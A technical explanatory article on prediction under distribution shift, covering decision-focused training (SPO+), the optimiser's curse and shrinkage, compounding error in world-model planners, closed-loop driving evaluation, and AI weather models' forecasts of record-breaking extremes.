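In the example above, g is 10. The model that predicted 36 and 35 minutes had ĝ = −1, which gives an SPO+ loss of 12. A model that predicted a two-minute advantage for the faster road would choose correctly and have an SPO loss of zero. Its SPO+ loss would still be 6, so training would keep moving its prediction away from the switching point. The SPO+ loss is zero once the predicted gap is at least half the true gap. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) still uses SPO+ in place of the SPO loss to keep the calculation manageable.

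Elmachtoub and Grigas tested the method on simulated journeys across a five-by-five grid with 40 stretches of road. They generated the cost of each stretch from five inputs, using formulas that ranged from a straight line to an eighth-degree polynomial, but most of the methods they compared could fit only straight lines. When the true formula was a straight line or a mild curve, ordinary least squares did about as well as SPO+, and slightly better when the data were noisy. As the curves got steeper, SPO+ generally led to the cheapest routes. With 1,000 training cases, it also clearly beat random forests, which can fit curves, but with 5,000 the two were about equal. A simulated investment problem with 50 assets gave similar results, though the curves had to be steeper before SPO+ did better.

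All the data were synthetic, and the same process generated the training and test cases. The experiments therefore show that SPO+ helps when a model is too simple for the process that generated its training data, but they don't test what happens when that process changes after training.

### The case for ordinary training

Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, showed that decision-focused training can be the slower way to learn when some setting of the model's parameters matches the truth exactly.

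In the simplest example, a planner chooses between two opposite actions, and the right choice depends on whether the input x, which lies between −1 and 1, is above or below zero. The model's switching point is θ. If θ is not zero after training, the planner chooses wrongly for inputs between zero and θ, and the expected regret is θ²/2. Ordinary regression estimates θ by averaging over all n past cases. If the noise in the outcomes has variance σ², the estimate has variance σ²/n and the expected regret is σ²/(2n).

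Decision-focused training gets less information from the data than ordinary training does. All values of θ between two neighbouring inputs in the data lead to the same decisions on every past case, so they have the same decision loss. Hu and colleagues ran 500 simulations at each of several sample sizes n, up to 2,048. Regret fell roughly in proportion to 1/n with ordinary training and to 1/n^(2/3) with decision-focused training. At those rates, cutting regret to a tenth takes ten times as much data with ordinary training and about 32 times as much with decision-focused training.

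The two sets of results are compatible. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's own simulations, least squares matched or slightly beat decision-focused training when the true formula was close to a straight line. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, read the work of Hu and colleagues as suggesting that decision-focused methods are useful mainly when the model has the wrong form. Nearly every model of real demand or traffic has the wrong form to some degree, so the choice of training method depends in practice on how wrong it is. A flexible model with plenty of data may be close enough for ordinary training to do better. Hu and colleagues see a larger role for decision-focused training with simple, interpretable models, which are bound to miss something.

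Elmachtoub and Grigas also point out that an ordinary prediction is useful to a person, who can judge whether to act on it. This seems a serious advantage. Doubling every predicted travel time leaves the fastest route the same, so the SPO loss is the same for a model that predicts 30 and 40 minutes for two routes and one that predicts 60 and 80. The difference matters to someone using those predictions to decide when to leave home. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest that developers could combine the SPO loss with squared error to get more natural-looking predictions.

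Predictions that rank options correctly but have the wrong scale can also lead to bad decisions after a shift. Suppose two roads take 30 and 40 minutes, and roadworks add 15 minutes to the faster one. A driver with accurate predictions can add the delay, get 45 and 40, and switch roads. If the predictions were 60 and 80, the same correction gives 75 and 80, and the driver stays on the slower road. A model trained only to get past decisions right may therefore be harder to correct when conditions change, even if it led to better decisions before the change.

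### Which shifts matter to a decision?

Most decision-focused training methods solve the optimisation problem repeatedly during training, which can take a very long time for problems such as planning routes for a whole fleet. A recent method by Wan and Liu avoids this with a loss based on how linear costs behave. Doubling all the predictions doesn't change the decision, and doubling all the true costs doubles the regret. The method therefore trains the model to predict only the proportions between the costs and gives more weight to cases where the costs are large. For true times of 30 and 40 minutes, which form a vector of length 50, the training target is (0.6, 0.8) with a weight of 50. Wan and Liu report decisions about as good as those of the leading methods, with training times shorter by orders of magnitude. Because the predictions are not in minutes, they suit an automatic planner better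 than a driver.

Liu's tutorial also discusses how to measure distribution shift when the aim is a good decision. Standard measures compare two distributions by how much probability has moved, or how far. Liu gives the example of a road with a fixed cost of 1 and another whose cost depends on the conditions. If the second road's cost rises by 5 in conditions where it was already the worse choice, a standard measure shows a large shift, but drivers should still take the first road. A tiny change can matter more when the two costs are nearly equal, because it can change which road is better.

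The cake shop can also have a harmless shift of this kind. Suppose mean demand falls from 100 to 95 and the standard deviation doubles to 40. The 60% quantile is still about 105, so the old order is still the best one and the expected regret is zero. But the shop's expected profit falls from 523 to about 415. A better forecast would not have changed the order, so a manager who blamed the forecast for the drop would be mistaken.

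A measure that Liu developed with Suhan Liu counts only the differences that affect decisions. Imagine taking a set of costs from the old distribution, choosing the action that is best for it, and paying for that action at costs from the new distribution. With the SPO loss ℓ, old distribution μ and new distribution ν, the measure is

W(μ, ν) = min over γ of E[ℓ(t_old, t_new)],

where γ is a way of pairing old cases with new ones. If every pair leads to the same action, the distance is zero. Because the formula uses the most favourable pairing, the result can understate the regret, and they define a pessimistic version with the least favourable pairing too. Both versions need actual costs from the new conditions, while some of the standard checks need only the inputs.

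Liu reports that, on real datasets, using the measure produced forecasts with lower decision costs when the task was to estimate a distribution between two observed ones, such as demand in a middle-income market from data on a poorer and a richer one. This is a mild form of shift, since the new conditions lie between familiar ones. Liu also says that most analyses of decision-focused learning cover a single decision at a single time, and that the theory is much less developed for sequences of decisions.

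Another idea in the tutorial is to collect data where it could change a decision. If a model predicts 30 minutes for one road and 60 for the other, give or take 5, further measurements are unlikely to change the route, and the developer can spend the effort on cases where the predicted times are closer. This saves money while conditions stay the same. But if a new toll or speed limit shifts the point at which the other road becomes the better choice, the developer may have little data near the new point.

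### The optimiser's curse

Optimisers can also overestimate the value of the option they choose. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased.

Suppose a company compares ten equally valuable projects. Its estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If the company picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will exceed the project's true value by 1.54 on average. The average overstatement is 0.85 with three projects and 2.51 with 100, so comparing more projects makes the winning estimate less trustworthy.

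The proof is short. Let V₁, …, Vₙ be the estimates, μ₁, …, μₙ the true values, and i the chosen option. If option b is truly the best, then Vᵢ ≥ V_b, because the company chose the highest estimate. Taking averages,

E[Vᵢ] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μᵢ].

The equality holds because the estimates are unbiased, and the last step holds because no option is worth more than the best one. The expected disappointment, E[Vᵢ − μᵢ], is therefore never negative. It is smaller when the true values are further apart, because estimation error then has less influence on which option is chosen. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected their simulated figures for this effect, but the pattern remained.

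The company may be disappointed with the result, but it lost nothing by choosing that project over the others, because all ten were equally good. The inflated estimate does harm when the company uses it for something else, such as deciding whether to start any project. If each of the ten projects would lose 1, the highest estimate will on average show a profit of 0.54, and the company may start a project when it should have started none.

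The remedy is to treat a surprisingly high estimate as partly luck. Smith and Winkler do this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as does a similar paper from a year later that its co-author recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post. In the simplest case, the true values of such projects are normally distributed around a mean m with variance τ², and the estimate V has an error variance of σ². The best estimate of a project's value is then

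m + k(V − m), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

This *shrinks* each estimate towards the mean, by more when the errors are large compared with the real differences between projects. If the projects are all equally valuable, τ² is zero and every estimate shrinks to m. If τ and σ are both 1, k is one half. In that case, the highest of ten estimates will on average be 2.18 above the mean, and the project behind it will on average be worth 1.09 above the mean, matching the shrunken estimate. The disappointment disappears on average because the formula already uses all the information about the project in V, including that V came out high.

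When all the estimates are equally reliable, shrinking them doesn't change their order. The company picks the same project as before but predicts its value more accurately. Its regret is also unchanged, averaging about 0.45 in this example, where the best of ten projects is worth an average of 1.54 above the mean. When some estimates are less reliable than others, shrinkage can also improve the choice. For example, with τ still at 1, project A might have an estimate 3 above the mean with an error standard deviation of 2, while project B has an estimate 2 above the mean with an error standard deviation of 0.5. The shrunken estimates are 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B, so the company should choose B.

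When software ranks options by their raw predictions, an unfamiliar option is more likely to come out on top by mistake, because predictions are usually least reliable for options unlike those in the training data. An AI agent that searches through thousands of possible actions has many chances to find one whose value its model has overestimated, and the errors can build up when it plans many steps ahead.

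Shrinkage also depends on past data, because m and τ² usually come from earlier projects. Suppose a recession lowers the value of every project by 1 and the company keeps using the old mean. If k is one half, its shrunken estimates will be too high by 0.5 on average, even if its raw estimates stay unbiased.

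## What happens when an AI system plans many steps ahead?

A robot vacuum cleaner that looks one move ahead needs one prediction for each option. If it plans 20 moves ahead, it has to predict the result of the second move from its prediction of the first, and so on. Nearly all of its predictions then start from other predictions rather than from observations.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, set out the usual procedure. For a robot with a camera, the state z is usually a compressed description of the image. To evaluate a proposed sequence of H actions, the planner applies the world model f again and again,

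ẑ(t+1) = f(ẑ(t), a(t)),

and measures how far the last predicted state is from the goal. That distance is the predicted cost of the sequence.

There are too many possible sequences to try them all. A common search method, the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), draws a few hundred sequences at random, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to them. After several rounds, it returns a plan. The robot carries out the first few actions, observes where it is, and plans again from there. Engineers call this loop *model predictive control*.

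### How small errors grow

Take a quantity that grows by 10% at each step, so that x(t+1) = 1.1x(t), and a model that has learned x(t+1) = 1.15x(t). One step ahead, the prediction is 4.5% too high, and a developer who tested only single steps might be quite satisfied with it. After 20 steps, the prediction is too high by a factor of

(1.15/1.1)²⁰ ≈ 2.4.

Starting from 1, the true value is 6.7 and the predicted value is 16.4.

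Errors don't always grow like this. For example, a heated room might keep 90% of its warmth from one hour to the next and gain 2 degrees an hour from a heater. If x(t) is how many degrees warmer the room is than the outdoors at hour t, then x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 2, and x settles at 20. An error of 5 degrees in the first reading shrinks by a tenth every hour and is down to 0.6 degrees after 20 hours. If the model overstates the heater's effect by 0.1 degrees, it adds a new error every hour while the old ones fade, and these errors never add up to more than 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 degree.

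Engineers call such a system *stable*. In this simple form, past errors fade when the multiplier is between −1 and 1. But a stable system can still have large errors. A model with the multiplier wrongly set to 0.95 would predict that the room settles 40 degrees above the outdoor temperature instead of 20.

### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* limits how much a model's errors can distort the estimated value of a course of action. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state its assumptions. The model and the real environment have the same states and actions, and each step brings a reward between 0 and 1. The agent follows the same *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, in both. In every state, the model's expected reward is wrong by at most ε_R, and its probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most ε_T, adding up the errors over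 all possible next states. Over H steps, the true value V and the predicted value V̂ then satisfy

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R H + ε_T H(H − 1)/4.

Reward errors add up in proportion to the number of steps. The effect of errors about the next state grows with the square of the number of steps, because a mistake about where the agent is at step 3 affects the predicted rewards at every later step. For endless tasks, a factor γ discounts later rewards, and 1/(1 − γ) replaces the number of steps. The bound is then ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/[2(1 − γ)²], where ε_R is the reward error and ε_T is the next-state error.

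Lobel and Parr found that the standard proof exaggerates. It lets the model misplace a fresh share of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. They instead track how much the true and predicted probabilities still overlap. At least 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step, which gives the bound

|V − V̂| ≤ H − (1 − ε_R)(2/ε_T)[1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^H].

For a model that gets all rewards right and misplaces 1% of the probability at each step (ε_T = 0.02), the two bounds are:

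| Steps planned | Highest possible value | Standard bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

At 1,000 steps the standard bound is useless, since no error can exceed 1,000. The better bound is hardly comforting either.

An agent that picks the best policy according to the model can lose at most twice this amount compared with the truly best policy. The chosen policy's predicted value is at least as high as the truly best policy's, so the loss can't exceed the sum of the model's errors on the two policies.

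The lemma's assumption about model error is demanding because it must hold in every state. Developers usually measure a model's average error on recorded data, and that average barely reflects errors in states that rarely appear there. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives another version of the lemma with an extra term for the difference between the agent's policy and the policy that collected the data. A planner that finds a better way to behave will depart from the old policy, so it will often rely on the model in states where nobody has checked its accuracy.

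### The search finds the model's mistakes

A planner can cause a distribution shift by itself, without an outside event like the rival shop closing or the bad flu winter in earlier sections. Agrawal and colleagues point out that developers typically train a world model on recordings of expert behaviour, but the planner then uses it to judge sequences of actions that no expert would try. The search is then subject to the optimiser's curse, and unlike a company choosing among ten projects, it can keep generating new options. Nothing in the predicted cost steers it away from regions with little training data.

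Agrawal and colleagues measured the effect in a simulated maze. One planner adjusted its actions by following the model's *gradient*, which shows how a small change in each action would change the predicted cost. The predicted cost fell steadily, but the true distance to the goal did not. The cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples actions at random, showed almost no such gap, and the researchers suggested that random sampling is more robust to model error.

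Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that CEM can fail in the same way if it searches for long enough. In their clearest case, a task called Wall, a simulated agent has to pass through a door between two rooms to reach a position shown in a picture. They used DINO-WM, a published world model, with its own planner on 148 problems. Each search ran as follows:

1. The planner drew 300 sequences of 25 actions.
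2. The model predicted where each would lead, one block of five actions at a time.
3. The planner kept the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost and drew 300 new ones from a distribution fitted to them.
4. After 30 rounds, it returned the average of that distribution as its plan.

Tian and colleagues also ran the current plan in the simulator after every round. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after the normal 30, even though the predicted cost kept falling throughout. When they extended the search to 60 rounds, the success rate fell to 28%. The planner solved 122 of the problems at some point in the normal 30 rounds, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122.

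They traced the failures to an error in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the pictures but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half the true change in position for each action. The error mattered little at first, when the candidate sequences differed a lot in quality. In round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20, only 44% did, so the planner was choosing mostly based on the model's errors. It settled on actions that were too large. The model predicted that one final plan would reach the goal, but in the simulator the plan ended on the wrong side of the wall. After further training on corrected positions, the success rate was 82%.

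Faulty labels can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in other tasks. In Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, the final plan failed on 16% of the problems that the planner had solved earlier. Only 3% of the actions were outside the range in the training data, and limiting each action to that range didn't reduce the share of failures. The planner had combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. In Wall, however, the same limit reduced the share from 52% to 37%.

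The model's own output barely helped to identify plans that would fail. On Wall, the predicted cost distinguished failed plans from successful ones about as well as random guessing. Checking whether the predicted final state resembled the training data didn't help either, since the search had found plans whose predicted final states looked realistic.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) offers weaker evidence of such losses. In 16 test cases, there were 9 successes when a single planning decision got 4 rounds of improvement, 8 with 8 rounds and 7 with 12. Both losses came from the same scene, so the decline could easily be peculiar to that scene.

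### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers noticed the problem well before the current generation of world models. Tian and colleagues cite 2019 work by Boney and others in which the predicted return of a plan stayed high during the search while the true return fell. Several remedies date from about the same time.

One way to limit compounding error is to simulate only a few steps at a time. MBPO, a method that Janner and others published in 2019, starts many short simulated runs from states in the real data and trains a policy on the results. With ε_T = 0.02, the standard lemma bounds the error at 49.5 for one run of 100 steps, and at only 0.1 for a run of five steps, or 2 in total for 20 such runs. But a short run doesn't reach distant consequences, so the agent needs a separate estimate of what happens afterwards, which can also be wrong.

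Another remedy is to penalise uncertainty. MOPO, which Yu and others published in 2020, learns from a fixed set of data and replaces the predicted reward r̂ with

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's uncertainty about action a in state s, and λ sets how much that uncertainty counts. Suppose an unfamiliar action has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, while a familiar one has 7 and 0.5. With λ = 1 the scores are 6 and 6.5, so the agent takes the familiar action. With λ = 0.5 they are 8 and 6.75, and it takes the unfamiliar one. A high λ protects the agent from the model's mistakes but also keeps it from good actions that the data happen not to cover.

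Developers often estimate the uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained models. Where the models disagree, at least some must be wrong. Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five predictors and raised the success rate on Wall from 39% to 61%. The developer has to train and run five models instead of one, and models trained on the same faulty labels may all make the same wrong prediction.

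Their own remedy uses a small extra network that estimates, from two consecutive predicted states, the sum of the actions between them. The planner then penalizes plans whose actions don't match this estimate. This *round-trip check* raised success to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube, and added at most 3.1% to planning time. It did not significantly help planners that rarely lost problems, and for one of them success fell from 67% to 52%. Developers would therefore benefit from testing whether a planner has the problem before trying to fix it.

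Developers can also retrain the model on the planner's own actions. Agrawal and colleagues ran their gradient-based planner's plans in a simulator and added the results to the training data. This requires an accurate simulator, or a robot that can safely make the mistakes, and it didn't improve the planner. They had more success training on recorded cases that they altered slightly to make the model's error as large as possible. The planner then matched or beat CEM in a tenth of the time on six simulated tasks and a set of recordings of human movement.

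Frequent replanning deals with compounding error more directly. In the example with 10% growth, a planner that observes the true value every five steps never uses a prediction more than 25% too high. On Wall, DINO-WM's standard procedure, which stops each search after 10 rounds and then replans, solved 88% of the problems by the second plan without any other repair. On Cube, replanning alone solved 70%, and adding the round-trip check raised that to 81%. But every new plan requires another search, and replanning can't undo an action such as driving off the top of the stairs.

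### Planning in unfamiliar mazes

Despite these ways to fail, a planner can cope with new conditions better than methods that learn a policy directly. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a planner that used a learned world model with five such methods. They trained them on random movements in 5, 10, 20 or 40 small mazes, then tested them in mazes with other layouts. Only the planner succeeded reliably in the new mazes, even after training on just five layouts. The other methods got worse as the layouts became less like those in training. When the researchers trained and tested in a single maze, every method reached the goal at least 97% of the time.

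The planner probably had an advantage in new mazes because walls stop the agent in the same way in every maze. The change of maze was a covariate shift, so the model could reuse what it had learned about single moves, whereas a policy that has learned which way to go in one maze can't reuse that in another. If the floor had become slippery, the same moves would have had different effects, and the planner would probably have lost its advantage.

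The planner did less well in a simpler setting with two rooms and plenty of good data, where it reached the goal in 80% of attempts and the other methods in 86% to 100%. When the training data contained no trips through the door, its success rate fell to 34%. Four of the other methods did worse, at 8% to 26%, but HILP still reached the goal in 100% of attempts. HILP learns a representation in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them. The planner was about 100 times slower than a typical policy, taking 13.4 seconds for an episode of 200 steps. Sobal and colleagues caution that they tested only simple navigation and that their results may not carry over to physical robots.

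### Do better predictions make a better driver?

A self-driving car needs to predict where other road users will go. Researchers usually compare prediction models on recorded traffic. They call this an *open-loop* test because no planner acts on the predictions. In a *closed-loop* test, a planner uses the predictions to drive, and each decision changes the situation it faces next.

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test. They combined several prediction models with two planners in 50 simulated scenes, such as merging traffic and pedestrian crossings. One planner used only the most probable path for each road user, while the other prepared for several possible paths and delayed committing to one. The driving score combines safety, progress and comfort on a scale from 0 to 1, and is zero for any scene in which the car causes a collision.

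| Source of predictions | Average error on recorded traffic | Score, planner using one path | Score, planner using several paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Simple rules of motion | 2.23 or 3.89 m, depending on the version | 0.697 | 0.748 |

Each error is the distance from the true path to the closest of up to six predicted paths. Wayformer was the most accurate of the learned models, but MTR-Mini, which has 86% fewer parameters than MTR, led to better driving with both planners. The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of learned model. The more careful planner scored about as well with simple rules of motion as the simpler planner did with perfect knowledge.

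Bouzidi and colleagues describe a cause of jerky driving that average prediction error doesn't capture. A car makes new predictions many times a second, and if they jump between "will turn" and "will go straight", the simpler planner keeps changing its plan. Prediction errors were also larger in the simulated driving tests. Wayformer's error rose from 0.57 metres on recordings from the same source to 0.87 metres in the simulations. The researchers think this was mainly because they had picked difficult scenes.

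With 50 scenes, a single collision changes the collision rate by two percentage points, so the small differences between learned models may be due to chance. The other road users also replayed their recorded movements instead of reacting to the car, and such reactions are part of what makes real traffic hard to predict.

Tests on recorded data can still help predict how well a system drives, depending on what they measure. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for complete driving systems on two benchmarks. Earlier work had found no reliable link between a system's average distance from the recorded path and how well it drove. But a combined score for qualities such as safety and progress ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as the closed-loop test (rank correlation 0.90). Progress along the route was the best single predictor, at 0.83,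 compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. Some very cautious systems scored well on the recordings but lost points in the closed-loop test for driving too slowly or running out of time.

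## Can AI models forecast events beyond anything in their training data?

The planner in the maze experiments coped with new layouts because walls stop an agent in the same way in every maze. It is less clear what a model will predict when an event is more extreme than anything in its training data. Weather offers the best evidence because forecasters archive their predictions, can check them against what happened, and can compare AI models with a method based on physics.

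The rival method, *numerical weather prediction*, starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how it will change. Researchers usually compare AI models with the version run by ECMWF, the European weather centre. ECMWF produces *HRES*, a single, highly detailed forecast, and an *ensemble* of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points. If 10 of the 50 exceed 35°C, the ensemble gives a 20% chance of that happening.

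An AI weather model learns from past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines old observations with a physics-based model. The AI model takes one state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six or twelve hours later, and uses that prediction to make the next one.

The equations of motion apply in the same way at 45°C as at 35°C, and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that they don't change beyond a historical record. A learned model, however, has only a few decades of examples, which don't determine what it should predict outside their range. The question is becoming more pressing because hot records on land now fall several times as often as they would in a stable climate.

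### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, each of which gives a single forecast rather than a range. The researchers divided the world's land outside Antarctica into a fine grid. For each grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Anything beyond those values in 2020 counted as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. By this definition, a mild January day can be a heat record, and one large heatwave produces many records in neighbouring cells.

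Over all days in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES did better at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The AI models forecast too few records, and the records they did forecast were too mild. Their errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, while HRES's errors grew much less. The pattern was the same in 2018.

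Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says the models behave as if they had "an implicit ceiling" at the most extreme values in their training data.

A weakness of the test is that a local record may not be new to these models, which were trained on data from the whole globe. A temperature that is unprecedented in London, for example, is ordinary in Seville. GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 also came from a version trained on data up to 2019, so some of the "records" may have been within the range of its local training data too.

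### Removing the strongest storms

Researchers can make sure that an event is new to a model by removing everything like it from the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train. A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

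They trained FourCastNet on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, with five copies of the model for each:

- all the data;
- the data without any moment when air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data;
- the data without a random quarter, but with all the strong storms kept;
- the data without strong storms in the Western Pacific;
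- the data without strong storms in the North Atlantic.

The researchers tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with central pressures below 970 hectopascals in ERA5. The models trained on all the data and those trained with a random quarter of it removed forecast the strengthening of these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weakly. The models trained without strong storms barely forecast pressures below 980 hectopascals. When started from a storm that was already stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023, but every forecast from these models showed it weakening at first.

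Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the models trained without strong storms forecast global weather and weaker storms about as accurately as the models trained with strong storms.

Models did much better when only one ocean's strong storms were left out of their training data. On three of the 13 Category 5 storms in the Western Pacific, the models trained without that region's strong storms did about as well as those trained on everything. They had apparently learned from strong storms in other oceans. All the training sets also included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help. Sun and colleagues explain that tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released as moist air rises, while storms further from the equator get theirs from contrasts in temperature. These results suggest that a model needs examples of the same mechanism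 at similar strength, which can come from another part of the world.

In 2024 Dubai had about twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a 2026 review, describes a later study by Sun and others in which GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, forecast the rain up to eight days ahead. Sun and others attribute this to similar events elsewhere in the training data and call the effect *translocation*. However, this is one event, and nobody removed those similar events from the training data to see whether the forecasts would get worse.

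An AI model can also misjudge how often extremes occur but still forecast particular ones well enough to be useful. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, studied this in a simulated climate, where they could calculate the true frequencies. They trained an AI model on 100 simulated years and used it to generate 50,000 summers. It misjudged the frequency of week-long heatwaves, even those expected about once a decade. But its forecasts were good enough to show which of 400 physics-based simulations were heading towards extreme heat. By copying those simulations and stopping some that were less likely to reach it, the researchers accurately estimated the frequency of heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years.

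### Why a forecast of the average understates extremes

In October 2026, two groups disputed what the record-breaking cases show: Van Velthoven and colleagues, and Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*). Developers usually train single-forecast AI models to minimise squared error, which makes the models forecast the mean of the possible outcomes. If a storm could pass north or south of a city, the mean is a weak, blurred storm over a wide area. Averaging physics-based forecasts blurs them in the same way. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a collection of forecasts for comparing models, includes a hurricane whose strength disappears from the mean of the physics-based ensemble because the mean combines several tracks.

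Even a perfect forecast of the mean will be too low, on average, for days chosen because they turned out to be extreme. Let Y be how far the temperature ends up above normal. Write Y = M + E, where M is the part that someone could predict from the available information and E is the rest. The best forecast under squared error is M. If M and E are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances τ² and σ², the average forecast for days that reached y is

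E[M | Y = y] = ky, where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

This is the same shrinkage factor as in the optimiser's curse, and it applies because a very high outcome is usually partly luck. Suppose the normal temperature is 25°C and k is 0.9. The average forecast is 38.5°C for days that reach 40°C, and 43°C for days that reach 45°C. The shortfall, (1 − k)y, grows linearly with the temperature, much like the errors Zhang and colleagues found. But this example has no ceiling, and on days when the forecast is 38.5°C, the average outcome is also 38.5°C.

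Scoring forecasts only on extreme days also rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who predicts record heat every day never misses a record, and the false alarms fall on days that aren't scored. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and ran other checks. One check used only cases where both GraphCast and HRES forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

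The argument about means explains why the AI models' forecasts were too mild, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES did better. Wessel and colleagues attribute HRES's smaller errors on records to its being a single physical simulation, which does not shrink towards the mean. But a single random draw from a perfect forecast distribution would be M + E′, where E′ has the same variance as E but is unrelated to it. On days that reach 40°C, this draw also averages 38.5°C, and its typical error is larger than the mean's because E′ adds noise. It would forecast about the right number of records, but not their size more accurately. Wessel and colleagues also found HRES above the ensemble mean in more than 80% of record cases, whereas a random draw from a well-calibrated, symmetric ensemble would be above it in about half. Something else must have helped HRES, such as a warm bias, better information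 or the choice of data used to score it.

One way to compare single forecasts more fairly is to first adjust them all with the same statistical method. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) does this and finds that GraphCast and FuXi give the most information about extremes in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds the models about equally informative. It traces most differences in their rankings to poor calibration, which worsens some scores more than others.

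### Giving a range of outcomes

The main evidence in the reply comes from newer AI models that produce their own ensembles. A planner can use such a model directly to estimate the chance of record heat, without treating a mean as a prediction of what will happen.

Wessel and colleagues tested two of Google's models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They again defined records relative to 1979 to 2017. They also included a version of ECMWF's ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since weather services rarely issue raw forecasts. They scored every case, whether or not it broke a record, so false alarms counted. The table's first column of results shows the improvement in the Brier score for record heat three days ahead. The last column shows how often records occurred divided by how often the forecasts implied they would, so a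 figure above 1 means the forecasts implied too few records.

| Ensemble | Improvement on ECMWF's raw ensemble | Share of heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

During the July 2022 heatwave, London's temperature on the 19th was higher than all 50 of ECMWF's forecasts made only 12 hours earlier. The AI models, particularly WeatherGen, still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

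The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models did, which means the raw ensemble missed many of its records because of poor calibration that a simple formula could fix. But the corrected ensemble also forecast too many records, which is one reason the AI models still had better scores.

Van Velthoven and colleagues looked further beyond the old records. They compared four AI ensembles (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini) with ECMWF's, also in 2022 but on a coarser grid and up to ten days ahead. Their main score for heat is

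S = ∫ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz, over all z above the threshold r,

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature of at most z, x is the actual temperature, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for every threshold above r, so lower is better. Suppose the old record is 40°C and a forecast gives an 84% chance of breaking it. If the temperature reaches only 38°C, the forecast still gets a penalty for the probability it placed above 40.

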